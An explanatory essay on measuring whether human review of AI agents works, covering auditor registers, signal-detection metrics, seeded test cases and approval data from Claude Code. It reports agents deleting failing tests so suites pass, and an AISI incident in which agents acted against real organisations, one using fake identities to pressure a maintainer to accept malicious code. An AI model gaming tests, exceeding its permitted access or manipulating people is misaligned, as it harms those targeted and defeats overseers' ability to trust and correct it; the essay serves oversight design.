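If laws require competence that is hard to see, somebody will sell certificates. An overseer might take a course, pass a multiple-choice exam and be no better at interpreting an agent than before. Employers would then have a document to show after an accident, and the public would trust the system more than it deserves. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course and could have claimed to be AI-trained, yet serious errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores considerably.

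Opponents of California's register raised a version of this objection. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill was premature because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality, Citizen Portal reported. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who urged legislators to pass the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets businesses trust financial statements. That comparison is too generous to AI auditing, because accountants have detailed standards for what a correct account contains, and nobody has written comparable standards for deciding why an agent deleted a test.

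Bennett's criticism is fair, but it is a better argument for claiming less about the register than for having none. A public list of auditors, with a way to report misconduct, can expose conflicts of interest and remove dishonest people even if it doesn't measure skill. The state would have to avoid presenting registration as proof of ability. Objective standards could also take a long time to develop, because people have to do and compare audits before anyone knows what a good one looks like.

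Strict credential requirements could also make the shortage worse. Requiring formal audit experience would exclude many of the researchers who best understand how models misbehave, and would favour large firms that have certificates but little experience of reading transcripts. A small charity that uses one AI tool can't send its only caseworker on a month-long course, but it can ask a shared reviewer to look at difficult cases.

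A certificate is more useful if it records how well the holder performed on specific tasks. An employer would learn almost nothing from "Completed AI oversight training", but much more from "Interpreted 40 unseen transcripts from this coding agent in March 2027, with these rates of missed failures and false alarms", provided that someone other than the course provider had set and marked the test. Candidates would still learn what the examiners like, and old cases would leak, so the examiners would need a steady supply of new ones. A good score would mainly show skill at interpreting failures with an established cause. For other failures, an employer has to look at how a reviewer argues from evidence. Other experienced reviewers can judge this, though they don't always agree.

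## Testing whether the oversight works

To find out whether human review of an AI agent works, a customer, an auditor or the manager who set up the review has to measure how often the reviewers catch bad cases and how often they flag good ones. The written policy and the reviewers' certificates aren't enough, because a supplier can truthfully promise that a person reviews everything its agent does even if that person only glances at each item before approving it.

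### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection problem. In each run, a reviewer sees some evidence that something is wrong. Bad runs usually show more of it than good ones, but some good runs look worse than some bad ones. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can tell bad runs from good ones. Her threshold is how much evidence she needs before she flags a run.

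The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. A reviewer who flags 30% of the bad runs and 30% of the good ones has a d′ of zero. The formula assumes that the evidence from good and bad runs follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true.

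Suppose that 50 of 10,000 agent runs are bad, and that a reviewer who catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones reads them all. She catches 40 bad runs, misses 10, and flags about 498 good ones. Only about 7% of her flags are correct, because good runs outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1. If following up each flag takes 20 minutes, the follow-up takes about 179 hours, on top of the reading.

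| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% | 179 hours |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 56% | 1% | 28 | 100 | 22% | 43 hours |
| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 95% | 20% | 47 or 48 | 1,990 | 2% | 679 hours |
| Higher sensitivity | 80% | 1.5% | 40 | 149 | 21% | 63 hours |
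| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 30 | 995 | 3% | 342 hours |

Training, fatigue and incentives can change a reviewer's sensitivity or their threshold for flagging. Practice on an agent's known failures might raise sensitivity, whereas the feedback in Wolfe's visual search experiments only lowered the threshold. A tired reviewer may overlook evidence, or may see it but lack the energy for the paperwork of flagging it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and such targets would tend to raise the threshold.

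A manager who sees the hit rate fall should also check the false alarm rate. If both have fallen, the reviewers have become more reluctant to flag, and changing their targets may help. If the false alarm rate has risen, the reviewers have become worse at telling good behaviour from bad, and they need rest, training or a better view of the record.

A review can be worthwhile even when few of its flags are correct. At $60 an hour, 179 hours of follow-up cost about $10,750, or roughly $270 for each bad run caught. That is cheap if a bad run can corrupt a customer's database but expensive if it only leaves an untidy file.

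Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Someone who approves all 10,000 runs unread is right 99.5% of the time, while the reviewer who catches 40 failures is right about 95% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that AI tools that help people assess evidence can shift the user's threshold without changing measured performance. Suppose two reviewers take a test in which half the runs are bad. The first flags 90% of the bad runs and 30% of the good ones, and the second flags 70% and 10%. Both are right 80% of the time, and they are equally good at telling bad runs from good ones. On the 10,000 real runs, the first would catch 45 failures with almost 3,000 false alarms, and the second would catch 35 with about 1,000.

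The best threshold also depends on what the reviewer already knows. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with an automated alarm should use two thresholds, flagging more readily when the alarm sounds and less readily when it doesn't. So a reviewer who mostly agrees with a good filter isn't necessarily careless, but she adds little protection against what the filter misses. This is another reason to hide the filter's results from her.

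### Planting known failures

Managers can measure reviewers' hit rate by mixing unlabelled seeded cases into ordinary runs and counting how many the reviewers flag. If they catch 27 of 30, the measured hit rate is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 73% to 98%. At the lower end the reviewers would miss about 13 of the 50 bad runs, and at the upper end only one. Even a score of 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a true hit rate of 88%. A drop from 27 to 24 the next quarter could easily be chance. Managers need about 140 seeded cases to estimate a hit rate of around 90% to within five percentage points either way.

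The total can also hide a weakness. The reviewers might have caught all 20 deleted tests but only 7 of 10 altered logs, and the altered logs may matter more.

To measure false alarms, a test must include innocent cases, and some of them should look bad, as in training. If reviewers flag 15 of 300 innocent runs, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%, or about 300 to 800 false alarms in 10,000 runs. That range is too wide for a manager to know how many people to hire for the follow-up. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues for testing, in each high-risk use, whether people both follow good AI advice and correct poor advice.

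Reviewers look harder during a seeded test if they know when it is happening, so the organisation should tell them that it plants cases but not when, and should spread the cases over months. An old date or the name of a cancelled project will reveal that a case is planted. Someone outside the review team should hold the answer key and intercept each correct flag on a planted case before it suspends a live agent.

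### Failures nobody thought to plant

A seeded test measures performance only on failures that its designers could imagine. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered failures it had not imagined. It had given agents access to the open internet for a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the exercise against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

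AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to download tools, and nobody was monitoring the exercise for anything worse as it ran. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff read the agents' activity, worked out what it meant and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A seeded test written before July would probably not have included a case like this.

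In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports the refusal, and adds that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

In signal-detection terms, the fake supporters were meant to move the maintainer's threshold. They provided no real evidence that the code was safe and only made it more awkward to say no. The maintainer could look at the code itself and had the authority to reject it, which many reviewers inside companies don't have.

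This was a success for human review outside a laboratory. We can't calculate a hit rate from it, because nobody knows how many similar submissions other maintainers have accepted. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and AISI doesn't count on vigilance to stop a more capable agent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people who monitor a system and step in only for exceptions need a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. When a failure is new, they may know only that the action is unusual, as AISI's security team did. An organisation can at least test whether its reviewers stop and ask when something looks strange, using incidents adapted from elsewhere and seeded cases written by outsiders who haven't seen the training material.

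It should also list every real failure that was discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint, and check whether a reviewer had approved the run. If reviewers approved eight of last year's ten such runs, a score of 90% on seeded cases is weak evidence that they catch real failures.

### Scoring the explanation

A test of oversight, like the feedback in training, should cover interpretation as well as detection. This requires cases with a known cause, and the surest way to get them is to create the cause deliberately. An engineer can put a faulty software test into a copy of a project, run an agent on it and keep the transcripts in which the agent deletes the test. She should then repair the test and rerun the task to confirm that the deletions stop.

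Before learning the answer, each reviewer divides 100 points among the rival explanations. Suppose that the real cause was the faulty test.

| Explanation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test (the real cause) | 60 | 10 |
| Misread instruction | 20 | 0 |
| Learned shortcut | 15 | 0 |
| Deliberate concealment | 5 | 90 |
| **Brier score** | **0.23** | **1.62** |

The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, treats the points as probabilities. It adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the real cause and 0 for the rest. Reviewer A scores (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 0.23. A perfect score is 0, and a reviewer who admits to having no idea and splits the points evenly scores 0.75. Reviewer B does much worse than that, which seems right, because B would have investigated the agent and left the faulty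 test in place.

A good score on one case can be a lucky guess, so it helps to ask the reviewer which log entries support the favoured explanation and what they would change in a rerun. The examiner can also release the evidence in stages and see whether the reviewer redistributes points among the explanations. Where two causes worked together, the reviewer should give each its own probability, because if the points must add up to 100, raising one cause means lowering the other.

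Testing oversight requires an agreed correct answer to compare the reviewer's decisions against. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a provider of hiring software that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own standard of fairness. It is unclear whether that standard binds the person who oversees the software for the employer, so it is also unclear which of her decisions count as errors. The same article describes expert testimony as the only viable way, for now, to prove that automation bias has occurred. An organisation could get better evidence about its reviewers as a group by giving them cases with undisputed answers and showing half of them a wrong AI suggestion and the other half no suggestion. This wouldn't prove what caused any individual decision.

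### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Most organisations will have a log of approvals long before they have a seeded test, but a high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are checking carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

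The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that the agent is good or that its users are careless. Suppose a user rejects 70 of 1,000 requests, which gives the same 93%. If 70 requests were bad and she rejected exactly those, her review was perfect. If 70 were bad but she rejected 70 at random, she caught about five bad requests and let 65 through. If only five were bad and she rejected them along with 65 harmless ones, the agent was good and she was too strict.

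A reviewer who approves every run may be right each time. If 0.5% of runs are bad, a batch of 100 will contain no bad runs about 61% of the time. A batch of 1,000 will contain none less than 1% of the time, so a reviewer who approves 1,000 in a row has almost certainly missed a bad run. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing roughly how common bad runs are.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was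 more sceptical and wrote that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often, which is also consistent with an increase from 5% to 9%.

The figures don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Anthropic adds that these people may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. It also says that software is unusually easy to check; a caseworker, for example, can't test a benefits decision by running it.

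More worryingly, among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks where it is hardest to follow what an agent is doing.

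Users also delegate execution decisions (how to do something) much more than planning decisions (what to do). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt set off around ten actions. Deleting a test is an execution decision, so a developer who chose the goal and approved the plan may never have decided anything about the test.

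Knowing the subject seemed to help. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. But Claude rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the measures of expertise and success aren't independent. Passing tests also counted as evidence of success, although an agent can make a test suite pass by deleting the failing test.

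Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though approval fatigue gives the argument some support. Its own alternative, an automated classifier that handles many of the approvals, also makes errors of interpretation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

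### Signs of nominal oversight

An article on the legal site Mondaq separates the control that a policy describes from the mechanism that makes it work, and both from the evidence that it worked in a particular case. Someone inspecting a review step can look for gaps between these. The following signs suggest that the review exists mainly on paper:

- Reviewers decide faster than they could open the record. Mondaq mentions reviewers who have to clear several hundred items a day, and 400 in eight hours leaves 72 seconds each.
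- They see the agent's summary or a confidence score, but not the log behind it.
- Approving takes one click, while rejecting takes a form and a manager's signature.
- The agent has already sent the message or changed the live system by the time anyone looks. Such a review may help to repair damage, but it isn't approval.
- Nobody can name a rejection that changed what happened.
- The approval rate stays the same after an update that doubles the number of complaints.
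- Two people each assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a hiring process with two designated overseers, once they wrote down who was responsible for what.
- The log shows who approved a case, but not what they looked at or why they accepted it.
- Reviewers never hear about the failures that others find later.

Most of these can have an innocent explanation. Some cases deserve only ten seconds, and a good agent on easy work may go months without a justified rejection. An inspector can learn more by picking ten approved cases at random and asking the reviewer to open what she saw and explain her decision. The inspector can also time how long she takes to suspend an agent in a test copy of the system. If she has to ask a colleague where the stop button is, the review has a problem that no approval log would show. The EDPS says it is a common mistake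 to assume that overseers know what to do, can do it and have fitting intentions.

### When a test fails

An organisation should decide before a test what score it needs and what it will do if the reviewers fall short, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to explain the result away. If it wants a hit rate of at least 80%, a score of 27 out of 30 doesn't establish that, since the confidence interval extends down to 73%. The reviewers would have to catch 29. A score of 27 may be good enough for an agent that tidies documentation while testing continues, but if the agent can change patients' records, the doubt is a reason to restrict its access.

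If misses cluster late in the shift or among the fastest decisions, the reviewers probably have too much to read. The volume then has to be reduced by running fewer agents or giving them less to do. Setting the filter to pass on fewer cases would only move the misses to where nobody sees them.

If reviewers keep missing one type of action, it is often safer to remove the agent's ability to take it. For example, a team can make test files read-only, though some agents will then look for another shortcut. AISI responded to its incident by building finer controls over what its test agents can reach online and introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

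Permissions can also direct reviewers' time to the actions that matter most, such as those that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that had to stop before each irreversible action would stop about 80 times in 10,000 actions. A person spending five minutes on each could check them all in under seven hours.

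Adding a second reader can reduce misses, but at the same time it can increase false alarms and follow-up work. Suppose both readers have the original rates of 80% and 5% and make their mistakes independently. If a flag from either is enough, they catch 48 of the 50 bad runs, but false alarms almost double to about 970 and follow-up takes 339 hours. If both must flag a run, they raise only about 25 false alarms but catch just 32 bad runs. Because readers' mistakes overlap in practice, the gain will usually be smaller.

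Retraining the reviewers may be worth doing, but it takes time and there is little evidence that it works, so the agent's access should stay restricted in the meantime.

If reviewers can't detect a serious failure and narrowing the agent's permissions can't prevent it, the organisation should stop using the system for that work, though it may not have to give up the system entirely. In the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee can limit a diagnostic tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Before restoring the tool, the hospital should test its reviewers again on cases they haven't seen, because they will remember the ones they missed.
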